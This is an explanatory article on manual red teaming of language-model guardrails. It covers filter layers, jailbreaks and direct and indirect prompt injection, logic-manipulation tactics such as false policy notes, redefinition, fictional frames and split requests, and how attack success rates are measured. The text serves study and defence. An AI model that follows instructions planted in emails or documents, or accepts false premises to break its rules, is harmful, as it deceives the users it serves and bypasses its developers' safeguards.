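# Manual red teaming of language model guardrails against prompt injection and logic manipulation

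## Guardrails, the attacks on them, and how success is counted

A large language model is a program that continues the text it receives. Companies build chatbots, search tools and office assistants on such models and set rules for them, such as refusing to help with weapons or disclose private files. A guardrail is any measure that keeps a model within its rules. Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before someone else does. AI developers took the term from military and computer security practice. In manual red teaming, a person devises each attack, reads the response and decides what to try next.

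Reports on these tests tend to end with a percentage, such as "3% of attacks succeeded." That figure means little unless the reader knows which guardrails were in place, what the attackers were trying to achieve, how much they could observe, and what the testers used as the numerator and denominator.

### One message through a guarded system

Suppose an employee, Dana, asks an office assistant that can read her mailbox to summarise an email from a supplier. In a fully guarded system, her request passes through four layers before she receives a summary.

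The input filter comes first. It is usually a second language model, often smaller than the main one, trained only to classify text. It scores how likely the incoming text is to be harmful and blocks the request if the score passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this kind that Anthropic put in front of its Claude models. The input filter runs before the model replies, so it cannot take the reply into account. If the developer has attached it only to what users type, it also never checks the supplier's email, which the assistant fetches afterwards. Attackers can also scatter fragments of a forbidden request through harmless material. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this got past Anthropic's earlier input filters, because the fragments form a recognisable request only once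 the model has put them together.

Developers can also write protective instructions into the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation. These might tell the assistant to treat emails as material to summarise and never as orders. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two refinements: one marks off the trusted text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model does not lose track of it. Unlike an input filter on Dana's typing, these instructions sit in the same context as the email, but this is also their weakness. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a language model receives data and instructions through one channel, much as older databases could mistake text typed into a web form for a command. A protective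 instruction is more text in that channel, and how strongly it affects the model depends on the model's training.

The third layer, trained refusal, is inside the model. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers train the model further on examples and human ratings until it declines certain requests. This layer works on the whole context and, unlike a list of banned words, can respond to meaning, but it extends only as far as the training generalises. NIST describes two ways around it. One is to use inputs that the safety training doesn't cover but the model can still handle, such as requests in an unusual encoding or a rare language. The other is to set one part of the training against another, most often the training to follow the user's instructions against the training to refuse.

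The last guardrail is the output filter. Sharma and colleagues built one that re-estimates, after every token (a word or fragment of a word), the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and cuts off the reply as soon as the estimate crosses a threshold. Such a filter can catch forbidden text however the user asked for it, but it evaluates only the reply. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers got models to replace sensitive chemical names with innocent words, so that the reply made sense only alongside the request. Their exchange classifier therefore evaluates the request and reply together. Even that would not help Dana if the assistant had deleted a file without telling her and then written her a flawless summary, unless the developer also routes the assistant's actions through the filter. None of these filters can check whether a premise in the text is true, which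 is one reason misleading reasoning gets through.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) divides the pipeline more finely, into six stages: training, input guard, input modification (which includes protective instructions), intervention in the model during generation, output revision, and output guard.

Guardrails are layered because each layer may stop attacks that another misses. Sharma and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model from accident research, in which the holes in one slice lie over the solid parts of the next. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. NIST warns that the failures of detection systems may be correlated with those of the models they monitor. Since the filters are often language models themselves, combining them will probably not give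 the full benefit of independence. Lowering a filter's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages, which are called false positives. A filter that blocked every message would catch every attack, so a catch rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate.

### Who attacks whom

Dana's request can illustrate all the main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, Dana herself is the attacker, and the supplier and his email are not involved. She words a request so that the assistant writes something its developer forbids, such as a forged medical certificate to excuse an absence.

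In a direct prompt injection, Dana again types the attack, but she targets the instructions the assistant works under. For example, her employer might use the system prompt to tell the assistant to leave the payroll folder alone. Dana then enters text made to look like a newer instruction from her employer that lifts the restriction. What she asks for need not be dangerous in itself, but she is working against her employer.

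In an indirect prompt injection, Dana is the victim. The supplier writes instructions to the assistant in his email, and the assistant follows them while working on her summary. The public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a very similar scenario. A user asks for her urgent emails, and a marketing message in the mailbox contains an instruction to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the summary looks ordinary and the user misses the deadline.

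Writers disagree on these boundaries. For Nasr and colleagues, a jailbreak defeats the model designer's intentions, while a prompt injection defeats the user's. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that people often conflate the two, and separates them by the adversary's goal. Luo and Han, following the software security organisation OWASP, treat jailbreaks as one form of prompt injection. In a January 2024 blog post, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Simon Willison criticised an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy for making this same mistake, as he sees it. The 2025 edition partly addresses his complaint by putting both under a wider heading, "direct prompting attacks".

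The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters in practice because guardrails have to judge them differently. A forged medical certificate is forbidden whoever asks for it, so a guardrail against jailbreaks can look at the content of the request. But "Forward this file to the accountant" is a reasonable instruction from the user and an attack when it comes from a supplier, so a guardrail against injection has to determine the source.

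Logic manipulation can be used in both prompt injections and jailbreaks. It gives a model false premises, redefined tasks or misleading frames from which breaking its rules seems to follow. This is a working term, as the literature has no settled one. Suppose the supplier's email states that, under company policy, a summary is complete only once the assistant has moved the original to an archive. If the policy exists, moving the message looks like part of what Dana asked for rather than disobedience. The attack exploits the assumption that statements about rules are true. Dana could use the same method for a jailbreak by inventing a circumstance in which the forbidden text would be legitimate. Nasr and colleagues give a purer example, in which the attack text redefined a model's assigned task as a different one and kept the original task as a supporting step.

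### What the attacker can observe, and what he knows

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the highest, called white-box, the attacker has the model's parameters and internal states and can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output. At the middle level, the attacker can submit any input and receives the reply with scores, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. If an attempt is refused but the scores show that compliance became more likely, the attacker can build on it, and a program can repeat this process through thousands of variations. At the lowest level, the attacker receives only the reply. NIST uses a similar scale, with "gray-box" covering the wide range between full knowledge and almost none.

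Manual red teamers usually work at the lowest level of access, because a person can do little with a table of gradients but can read a refusal and notice which part of the request prompted it.

An attacker can know how a guardrail is designed without having access to its internals. For example, he may have learned from a published paper that a product has an output filter and how that filter works, but see only the product's replies. Security testers generally assume that the attacker knows the design. This convention goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy has everything except the key. Designs leak, employees change jobs, companies publish their methods, and a patient attacker can infer a good deal by probing, so a defender who relies on secrecy may not find out when the design becomes known.

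A result from Nasr and colleagues shows that keeping a defence's design secret can add little protection. MELON, a defence against indirect injection, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden dummy task. If the same actions appear in both runs, MELON concludes that they came from the retrieved material and not from the user. An automated search given no information about this check succeeded 76% of the time with one model, and 95% of the time when given full details of the defence.

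These generous assumptions change what a result means. Nasr and colleagues also allow the attacker ample computing power, because they are testing whether a defence can fail, not how much effort that takes. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, contestants could read the conversation leading up to their injection and knew the exact action they had to provoke, although they did not get the full definitions of the assistant's tools. A real supplier would know much less about Dana's mailbox. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. This bound does not measure how often attacks happen in the world.

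The version of the system being tested also matters. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists several possibilities, from an early model without safety measures to the released product with all its filters and monitoring. Testing a model that has refusals but no filters can provide evidence about the refusals, but not about whether a customer would get the same reply.

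### Who proposes the attack, and who judges it

Ahmad and colleagues call red teaming manual when people write the prompts and assess the outputs. They call it automated when AI models or templates generate the prompts, sometimes with a classifier to grade the results. Mixed methods combine the two. For example, people might write a first set of attacks, which a program then uses to generate more.

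In practice, writing attacks and grading them are separate tasks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. In some, one participant writes prompts while others judge and report. In others, a numerical score directly guides the search for the next attack. It is therefore worth asking of any test both who or what writes the attacks and who or what grades them.

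In manual testing, a person proposes each new attack, while in automated testing a program does. NIST describes the usual automated setup as three models: an attacker that writes candidate attacks, a target that responds to them, and a judge whose verdict guides the attacker's next attempt. A person writes the attacker's instructions but need not intervene once the test is running. Testers can also replay a static test set, a fixed list of known attacks that stays the same however the target responds.

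Manual testing can also use automated judges to decide whether an attack succeeded. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, people wrote the attacks, while a program checked whether the assistant had carried out the harmful action and a language model scored the visible reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack. This still counts as manual red teaming as defined above, because a person chose each attempt after reading the last response. However, errors by the automated judges affect the success rate.

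### Two success rates

Suppose that testers pursue D forbidden goals and make N attempts at each. Let I(d, n) equal 1 if attempt n at goal d succeeds and 0 if it fails. The two rates in common use, which Luo and Han set out side by side, are then:

Per-attempt success rate = (sum of I(d, n) over all goals and all attempts) ÷ (D × N)

Per-target success rate = (sum, over all goals, of the largest I(d, n) among the N attempts) ÷ D

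The largest value for a goal is 1 if any attempt at it worked, so the second formula counts the goals that attackers achieved at least once. The two formulas can give very different results, for example in a hypothetical test with five goals and a hundred attempts at each.

| Forbidden goal | Attempts | Successes | Fell at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 100 | 1 | yes |
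| 3 | 100 | 2 | yes |
| 4 | 100 | 4 | yes |
| 5 | 100 | 7 | yes |
| All | 500 | 15 | 5 of 5 |

The per-attempt rate is 15 ÷ 500, or 3%, and the per-target rate is 5 ÷ 5, or 100%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its product stopped 97% of attacks, even though attackers achieved every goal at least once. If all fifteen successes had been on goal 5, the per-attempt rate would still be 3%, but the per-target rate would be 20%.

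The success rate for a single attempt is relevant to someone worried about a casual attacker, while the rate over repeated attempts is relevant to someone worried about a persistent one. The rate over repeated attempts is meaningless without the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The paper also gives examples of researchers comparing one kind of rate with the other. One study reported 89% for its own method and 31% for an older method on the same model, but the 89% came from the best of 392 responses to each question and the 31% from a single response.

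Neither rate measures whether one strategy worked on every question or each question needed a different one. Sharma and colleagues therefore look for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed forbidden answers to most or all of a set of questions. They reason that a novice attempting something as complicated as a chemical weapon would need reliable help at many steps, so one lucky answer would not be enough.

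The success rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Dziemian and colleagues let contestants try an attack as often as they liked and submit it for judging only when they wanted to. They logged 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. They report a success rate of 3.2% per attempt, which would be 12.8% if calculated per submission. The lower figure counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, which is probably right for most of them. Contestants could also switch freely between models and scenarios, so the overall rate reflects where they chose to spend their time as well as how strong the defences were.

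Then there is the judge. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate one should expect to measure is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each. Because its mistakes run in different directions, it reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

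When guardrails are strong, failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes can outnumber the real successes. If the true success rate is 0.5% and the judge catches every success but also passes 2% of the failures, the measured rate is about 2.5%, most of it error. The per-target rate is distorted more, because one mistake is enough to count a goal as broken. If the judge's errors are independent, a goal that no attack achieved in a hundred attempts still has an 87% chance of being counted as broken. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

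A test with badly chosen goals is unreliable even if its judge is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues checked whether answering ten questions that another research team had listed under political uses forbidden by OpenAI would break the company's policy. One clearly would, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. A model that answered the two harmless questions would have counted as jailbroken without breaking any rule.

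## How a manual red-team exercise is run

Before the first attack, a company must decide which outcomes count as failures, who will test the model, what instructions the testers will get, and how much access and time they will have. Most of these decisions affect the attack success rate it later reports. After the attacks, someone has to check the claimed successes, report them, repair the model and test it again.

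*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes these stages for an early large exercise at Anthropic, in which 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks on the company's models. The procedure is still instructive, although the models are long out of date. Feffer and colleagues reused its instructions in an experiment in 2026.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

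Ganguli and colleagues chose not to define harm because they considered it too subjective. They gave the crowdworkers a short list of example topics and otherwise left the judgement to them. This invited attacks that nobody at the company had thought of, but it also left some kinds of attack untried. No crowdworker tried to get the models to write malicious software, although the models had been trained partly on Python code. In informal attacks, staff got offensive output by asking a model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data.

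Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), writing for Scale AI in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, recommend settling the definitions first. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and public bodies. Before testing a model for help with cyberattacks, it writes a taxonomy of eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate, along with rules for scoring the results. The topic of a request is a poor guide to its danger in this field. For example, security teams and attackers both use port scanners to find open ports on a network, so scoring by topic would treat their requests alike.

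A taxonomy written in advance can still omit whatever its writers didn't anticipate, and many researchers don't write their own. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of attack prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews are better evidence about how researchers define their tests than about how professional testers attack. Ten of the 22 had reused other people's collections and generally adopted the definitions of harm that came with them. One interviewee, however, threw out 100 copyright prompts because he disagreed with their labels.

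Interviewees who decided for themselves what to test found the choices awkward. One put requests for illegal advice ahead of fake news about celebrities, which he thought less serious. Another was working abroad and could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, since the law differed between his two countries. One team fixed 22 categories of risk before it began, an approach that may miss unexpected risks. Another collected real conversations first and then sorted them into six types, which makes the list depend more on who does the sorting. All 22 interviewees had trained in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming, although one pointed out that only a professional can judge whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate.

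### Choosing the testers and giving them time

Ganguli and colleagues recruited 307 testers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Paying by the set rewarded speed, and some workers reused a template, asking for an insult beginning with one letter and then another. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so the exercise had much less variety than one would expect from 324 testers. Some testers were also much better at attacking the model than others. The main results still held when the researchers adjusted for these differences.

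In the 38 manual exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers ranged from members of the public to licensed professionals. Pay ranged from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for an expert, and time from thirty minutes to two weeks. One exercise capped each message at 30 words, which would rule out any attack that needs a long false premise. Human testers usually attacked through a chat window, while automated attackers connected directly to many kinds of system. Oathout and colleagues argue that testers should have the same access as real attackers. For cyber misuse, this means testing the model as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and having security experts judge whether what it builds is dangerous.

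### How the instructions affect the result

Ganguli and colleagues told their crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly", to keep to one topic per conversation and to avoid obvious profanity. Instructions for professionals often include rules of engagement. One set in Feffer and colleagues' review forbade destructive actions but asked testers to document whether they could have carried them out. Instructions for automated attackers, by contrast, commonly tell the attacking model that no ethical or legal constraints apply to it.

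Feffer and colleagues tested how much such wording matters, using a language model instead of human testers. They started from five sets of instructions that real organisations had written for human testers, including Anthropic's from 2022. A language model then rewrote each set to target one of three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, or harm to a person's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only the category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed added a particular poison.

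This gave 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 versions. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and an automated procedure refined them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Discarding faulty responses left 20,812 results. Another language model scored each result out of ten, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / in most detail | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
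| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With worked examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The effect of more specific instructions depended on the harm and the target. For psychological harm, the success rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7% as the instructions became more specific. For the other two harms, it only fell. Attacks on GLM-5.2, the largest target, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and about 5% of the time when they were more specific, probably because the resulting requests triggered more refusals. A company that had its testers try only the most notorious dangers could therefore get a reassuringly low success rate from a model that fails more often on vaguer requests.

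Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the kind of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, against 1.31 for a typical change of target model. If the success rate started at 17%, these factors would raise it to about 20% and 21%. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the model being tested, which is a good reason for caution when comparing two success rates. The finding is weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because some harms are easier to elicit however the request is worded.

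The results for examples and definitions are less certain because whether a version contained them depended on which of the five original sets it came from, and those sets differ in many other ways. The statistical analysis also doesn't account for likely similarities among the hundred attacks written from each version, so it probably overstates the significance of the results. The main patterns recurred when the researchers used a leading commercial model as the attacker and as the target, but human testers might respond differently. For example, a definition of harm may make a language model more cautious about writing attacks, while it might only help a paid tester understand the job. Feffer and colleagues present the simulations as a reason to run such studies with people, not as a replacement for them.

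### The tester's loop

In the Anthropic exercise, a tester began by writing a short description of the planned attack. The model produced two replies to each message she sent, so each message had two chances to work. She picked the more harmful reply before writing her next message, and her choices became training data. Most conversations lasted one to four turns, and at the end she rated her success from 0 to 4. She did not know which of several models she was attacking.

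The choices and ratings leave out most of the tester's work. Between messages, the tester judges the last reply, works out which part of the attempt helped, keeps that part and changes something else, a step that a static test set lacks.

Suppose a tester is trying to get Dana's office assistant to write a forged medical certificate, and the assistant refuses. A pass/fail score records every refusal as a zero, but different refusals may give the tester different information. If the same stock sentence comes back immediately each time, that suggests an input filter blocked the message before it reached the model. A reply that discusses the certificate but objects to inventing a doctor's signature suggests that the model processed the whole request and that the signature caused the refusal. A reply that starts to appear and stops mid-line points to an output filter.

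These are only guesses, since a model can also learn to give stock refusals, but the tester can check a guess by changing one thing and seeing what happens. The developer also needs to know which guardrail stopped each attack. If the input filter stopped them all, the exercise has provided no evidence about the trained refusals behind it, and the developer should know that before loosening the filter.

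Refusals also come at different points in a conversation. Ganguli and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which the model answered a harmful question at first and became reluctant only as the requests got worse. In another, the model kept helping, with invented information, before it refused. Someone who scored only the last reply would count both as successful defences. Interviewees told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a model can also open a reply with a refusal and then supply the harmful answer in the same reply.

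Much of the research on attack prompts leaves out the back-and-forth with the model. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees had concentrated on single messages, even though some thought models were weakest in conversations. One had found that a model could refuse a dangerous request made openly but answer it in a longer conversation that hid its purpose. Twenty of the interviewees thought of red teaming as a search through all possible prompts, and judged a method by its success rate and how much of that space it covered. A person working by hand will never cover much of the space, but her advantage is being able to use each reply to decide what to try next.

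### Checking the claimed successes

The crowdworkers at Anthropic claimed success in about 35% of their attacks. To find out whether others would agree, Ganguli and colleagues took 1,000 attacks, half of them on a model with protective prompting and half on one with safety training, and had three reviewers rate each conversation on the same scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

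κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, and κ is 0.5 if raters would agree half the time by chance but actually agree three quarters of the time. Across the three reviewers and the original attacker, κ was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. It reached 0.55 when they left out the attacker's own rating. Ganguli and colleagues call this poor to fair agreement. A success rate based on one person's opinion is therefore uncertain even if that person is honest and careful, so some exercises have several people check each result, as one with professional testers did in 2024.

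Reviewers disagree partly because some cases are hard to judge. If a model answers a question about bomb-making with fictional instructions that could never work, one reviewer may count the attack as a success because the model engaged with the request, while another may count it as a failure because nobody could use the answer. Many crowdworkers would not know whether the instructions worked, and Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which of their testers had the expertise. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. People cannot read that many, so organisers turn to automated judges, which also make errors.

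Scale's method breaks the verdict into two scores. Graders first score what the user asked for, using the prompt alone. They then read the reply and score how much closer it brought the user to causing harm, based on what the user would still have to do. For example, a working attack program scores higher than an explanation of the attack because the user no longer has to write the program and only needs a target. Graders score the prompt first because the same prompt can look innocent after a harmless reply and malicious after a dangerous one.

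The two scores together determine how serious a finding is. In an example from Oathout and colleagues, a working scanner is a medium finding if the user asked to check his own code and a critical one if he named a victim. Graders score the whole conversation, so an attacker gains nothing by splitting a tool into three harmless-looking pieces. They also ignore cover stories, such as a claim to be a professional security tester, and score what the request asks for. This is a sensible answer to logic manipulation, since neither the model nor the grader can check the claim, but it means that the score doesn't change when the claim is true.

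Scale also tests for excessive caution, which an attack success rate does not measure. It writes four versions of the same topic and checks that the model becomes more careful as the risk rises. It counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

In September 2026 Scale ran 1,849 cyber misuse prompts against six models. Instead of the two-score method, it used a language model as the judge, which marked a violation when a reply was oriented toward offense and specific enough to act on. The worst result came from an open-we​ight model, one that anyone can download and run, with violations on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best were under 1%.

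Scale describes the prompts as "human-authored", but it has an interest in selling the product, and the description does not show how much help the writers had from software or earlier prompts. Even if people wrote every word, running a static set of 1,849 handmade prompts is not manual red teaming. A rate under 1% shows that a model resists those particular prompts, but a person who could read the refusals and try again might succeed considerably more often.

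### Reporting, repair and retest

The people who repair a model need the conversations themselves, ranked by urgency, which is why testers assign severity grades like Scale's. Outsiders need to know how the testers worked. Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing what instructions the testers were given. They suggest that a company which fears misuse of the exact text should at least describe its main features, such as its length and whether it defined harm. Practice falls well short of this, and some published reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions at all.

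Companies have reasons to say little about their red teaming. Ganguli and colleagues observe that the results can embarrass an organisation or expose weaknesses it hasn't yet fixed. They published their attacks anyway, after filtering out what looked like personal information, but conceded that someone could use the data to train a more harmful model.

Their exercise is also an example of repair and retesting. The researchers used the testers' choices between paired replies to train a second model to score how harmless a reply was. Most of these choices came from 17,739 attacks on the largest model with protective prompting. In one repair, called rejection sampling, the system generated 16 replies to each message and showed the tester only the two that scored best. In the other, the researchers trained the chat model itself to produce replies that the scorer rated highly. Crowdworkers then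 attacked the repaired models, along with an unprotected model and one protected only by a prompt containing 14 example conversations.

The testers rated rejection sampling as clearly the hardest to beat, although the researchers believe it succeeded partly by giving evasive answers. The protective prompt made no discernible difference. This surprised the researchers, because the same kind of prompt had looked effective in their earlier work with a fixed list of prompts. They suggest the fixed prompts were less adversarial than people holding a conversation.

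The results for the trained models are harder to interpret. Larger models were harder to break according to the harmlessness scorer, but the researchers had trained the models to do well on that scorer. The testers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. Although raters disagreed with one another, their ratings are probably the better evidence because nobody had trained the models to do well on them. Every version still produced some harmful replies.

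A retest is useful only if the testers can devise new attacks. Replaying the old ones shows whether the developer has blocked them, but a model can learn to refuse those attacks while still being vulnerable to slight variations. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues complained that many attack methods capture only narrow behaviours, which makes the repairs based on them narrow too.

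### The strain on testers

Red teaming exposes people to unpleasant material, and they often have to ask the model for it. After interviewing specialists who protect content moderators, Ganguli and colleagues warned their testers about what they might see, let them choose topics they could tolerate and encouraged them to take breaks. Reviewers, who read other people's attacks, could preview a conversation and skip it. Skipping did not reduce their pay, because they were paid by the hour.

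The researchers also asked the reviewers to rate their feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for upset and 0.24 for afraid, compared with 1.73 for attentive. These results are encouraging, but they come from 49 optional responses by 15 people, and anyone who found the work distressing may have stopped answering or left. Automated attacks can also expose reviewers to distressing material. Feffer and colleagues came across accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output of their simulated attacks.

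Valen Tagliabue, a professional jailbreaker with a background in psychology and cognitive science, described a different kind of strain in an interview with the Guardian. According to LiFO's Greek report on the interview, *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»*, he specialises in emotional attacks, which may involve flattering a model, confusing it or adopting a cruel or abusive role. One evening he felt euphoric after manipulating a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, but the next day he cried. He said he had spent hours manipulating something that answered him, and that this affects anyone who isn't a sociopath.

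To Vima's *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026), which also draws on the Guardian interview, reports that Tagliabue won HackAPrompt, a public contest that attracted 30,000 people within a year, and spent much of 2025 working with Anthropic to explore the limits of Claude. He now spends a growing share of his time on more abstract research, including how models work internally.

Tagliabue's experience suggests a gap in the usual precautions, though one case can't show how common such distress is. Warnings and previews protect people from what they read, but he was upset by what he had spent hours doing. Rest breaks and a free choice of methods might help, but an employer who restricts the methods also narrows the test, because real attackers will use the ones testers would rather avoid.

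## How misleading reasoning gets past a filter

Attackers who work by hand often give a model a reason to break its rules instead of demanding that it do so. Their prompts can be polite and ordinary, with no dangerous terms. Testers repeatedly describe four forms of this logic manipulation, each of which exploits a different assumption behind the guardrails.

### Four forms and the assumptions they exploit

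An attacker can present a forbidden act as a prerequisite for the permitted task. In an example from Nasr and colleagues, an office agent read a planted notice about access rules that required it to add an outsider to the company's chat workspace before carrying out the user's request. The agent's protective prompt repeated that request as a reminder, on the assumption that attacks work by distracting the model. But the notice had made the harmful step look like part of the task, so the reminder gave the model no reason to skip it. This notice came from an automated search, but human testers also use the tactic.

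Redefinition changes what a word or a task means, exploiting the assumption that words keep their usual meanings. In the agent competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, one attack described a setting that switches off a coding agent's permission checks as one that makes them stricter. A filter learns from labelled examples which phrases tend to accompany harm, so once an attacker has given a forbidden thing a harmless name, later messages contain little for the filter to recognise. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) surveyed professional testers at Scale AI who had encountered a similar defence inside the model, which seemed to them to turn replies into gibberish whenever certain terms came up. Several reported that substitute words and new definitions often got round it.

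An attacker using a fictional or hypothetical frame asks for forbidden material as part of a story, a game or a thought experiment. Developers want their models to help with crime novels, so a guardrail has to treat describing a crime differently from assisting one. That distinction relies on the assumption that what happens in a story is of no use outside it. Most fictional murders contain nothing a reader could use, but accurate instructions work just as well when a character recites them. With agents, the assumption is that simulated actions have no consequences. An email might persuade Dana's office assistant that her mailbox is a simulation, but any message the assistant deletes is still gone. Fictional framing doesn't always work, and Scale's testers found several of the defences they attacked in 2024 unusually resistant to it.

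The last form splits a harmful request across several turns that each look harmless. Someone who wants to forge a medical certificate might ask about its usual contents, layout and tone in separate messages, each of which many people could send for innocent reasons. A guardrail that checks messages one at a time can catch this only if at least one message is recognisably harmful on its own. A model trained to refuse harmful requests can have the same weakness, even with the whole conversation in its context, because, as Li and colleagues point out, developers often train refusal on short conversations with a single request.

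In all four forms, the harm depends on something outside the passage the filter checks, such as whether a rule exists, how an earlier message defined a word, or what the user will do with a story. A filter that looks for hostile wording has nothing to detect, and training it on more examples of it would not help.

### A false policy in a document

Suppose Dana asks her assistant to summarise a caterer's proposal for the office summer party. Near the end of the proposal, the caterer has added a short note falsely claiming that, under office policy, summaries of proposals leave out prices until the client and the supplier have met. The assistant leaves out the prices, and Dana doesn't find out that the caterer has doubled them since last year.

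Each of the four guardrail layers could work as designed and still miss this note. Even if the input filter scans attached documents, the note reads like an ordinary sentence about paperwork. The protective instructions forbid the assistant from taking orders from documents, but the note is phrased as a fact about the office rather than an order. Trained refusal doesn't apply because leaving prices out of a summary isn't forbidden. The output filter receives a summary that is polite and accurate but omits the prices.

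The company could use a stricter input filter that blocks any passage about what a summary should contain. This would catch the caterer's note, but also a genuine rule from the personnel department that summaries of staff files must leave out salaries. The two rules have nearly the same wording but different issuers, and a filter cannot tell from the sentence alone that the caterer has no authority over Dana's summaries.

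The cost of a stricter filter can be worked out. Suppose the filter gives each passage a score s and blocks it if s is above a threshold t. Then

detection rate = P(s > t, given a false policy)

false positive rate = P(s > t, given a real policy)

If attackers imitate real policies so well that the wording contains no clue, the filter's scores for real and false policies have the same distribution. The filter then blocks the same proportion of each at every threshold, which is no better than blocking passages at random. Suppose the assistant reads 2,000 real policies and 10 false ones in a month. To catch nine of the false ones, the filter would have to block about 1,800 of the real ones. If the company could tolerate only 200 blocked policies, the filter would catch about one false one.

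Real attackers usually leave some clue, such as a rule that happens to benefit the sender, so a good filter would do better than this. But false policies are so rare that most of the policies even a good filter blocked would be legitimate. Given 10 false policies and 2,000 legitimate ones, a filter that caught 90% of the false policies and blocked 5% of the legitimate ones would stop 9 attacks and 100 legitimate policies, so about 92% of what it blocked would be legitimate.

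Scale's testers encountered this trade-off. One said that the defence that produced gibberish could ruin the answer to a general question about what doctors do, because the answer would eventually mention disease. Another found that a different defence refused to discuss simple, harmless subjects. These remarks come from an optional survey about experimental defences on a small 2024 model, so they don't show how common the problem is.

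### How often testers use these tactics

Li and colleagues published 537 successful jailbreaks, containing 2,912 prompts, from a study of four defences. Scale's testers got past these defences on between 52% and 88% of the forbidden goals. They labelled each jailbreak with one of seven tactics, which Scale had developed over dozens of commercial projects. The labels don't exactly match the four forms above. Splitting a purpose over several turns has its own label, "hidden intention streamline". "Request framing" covers false premises and hypothetical scenarios, as well as urgency and emotional appeals. "Obfuscation" covers renaming a forbidden thing, as well as encoded text and foreign languages.

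Testers labelled each attack with its dominant tactic, even if it combined several, so the labels undercount tactics that played a supporting part. The collection contains only successful attacks, so it can't show how often any tactic failed. Obfuscation, split purposes and even plain direct requests worked against all four defences. On the study's main set of forbidden goals, about 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn. At most that share relied on splitting the purpose, since testers may also have used several turns to rephrase a refused request or ask for more detail.

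Dziemian and colleagues had language models tag the attacks from the agent competition and condense the tags into a list of strategies, which the researchers edited down to 27. Each attempt received about four of these labels on average. The table gives counts for the labels closest to logic manipulation.

| Strategy label | Attempts | Share of all attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a legitimate reason for the action | 138,511 | 51% | 3.5% |
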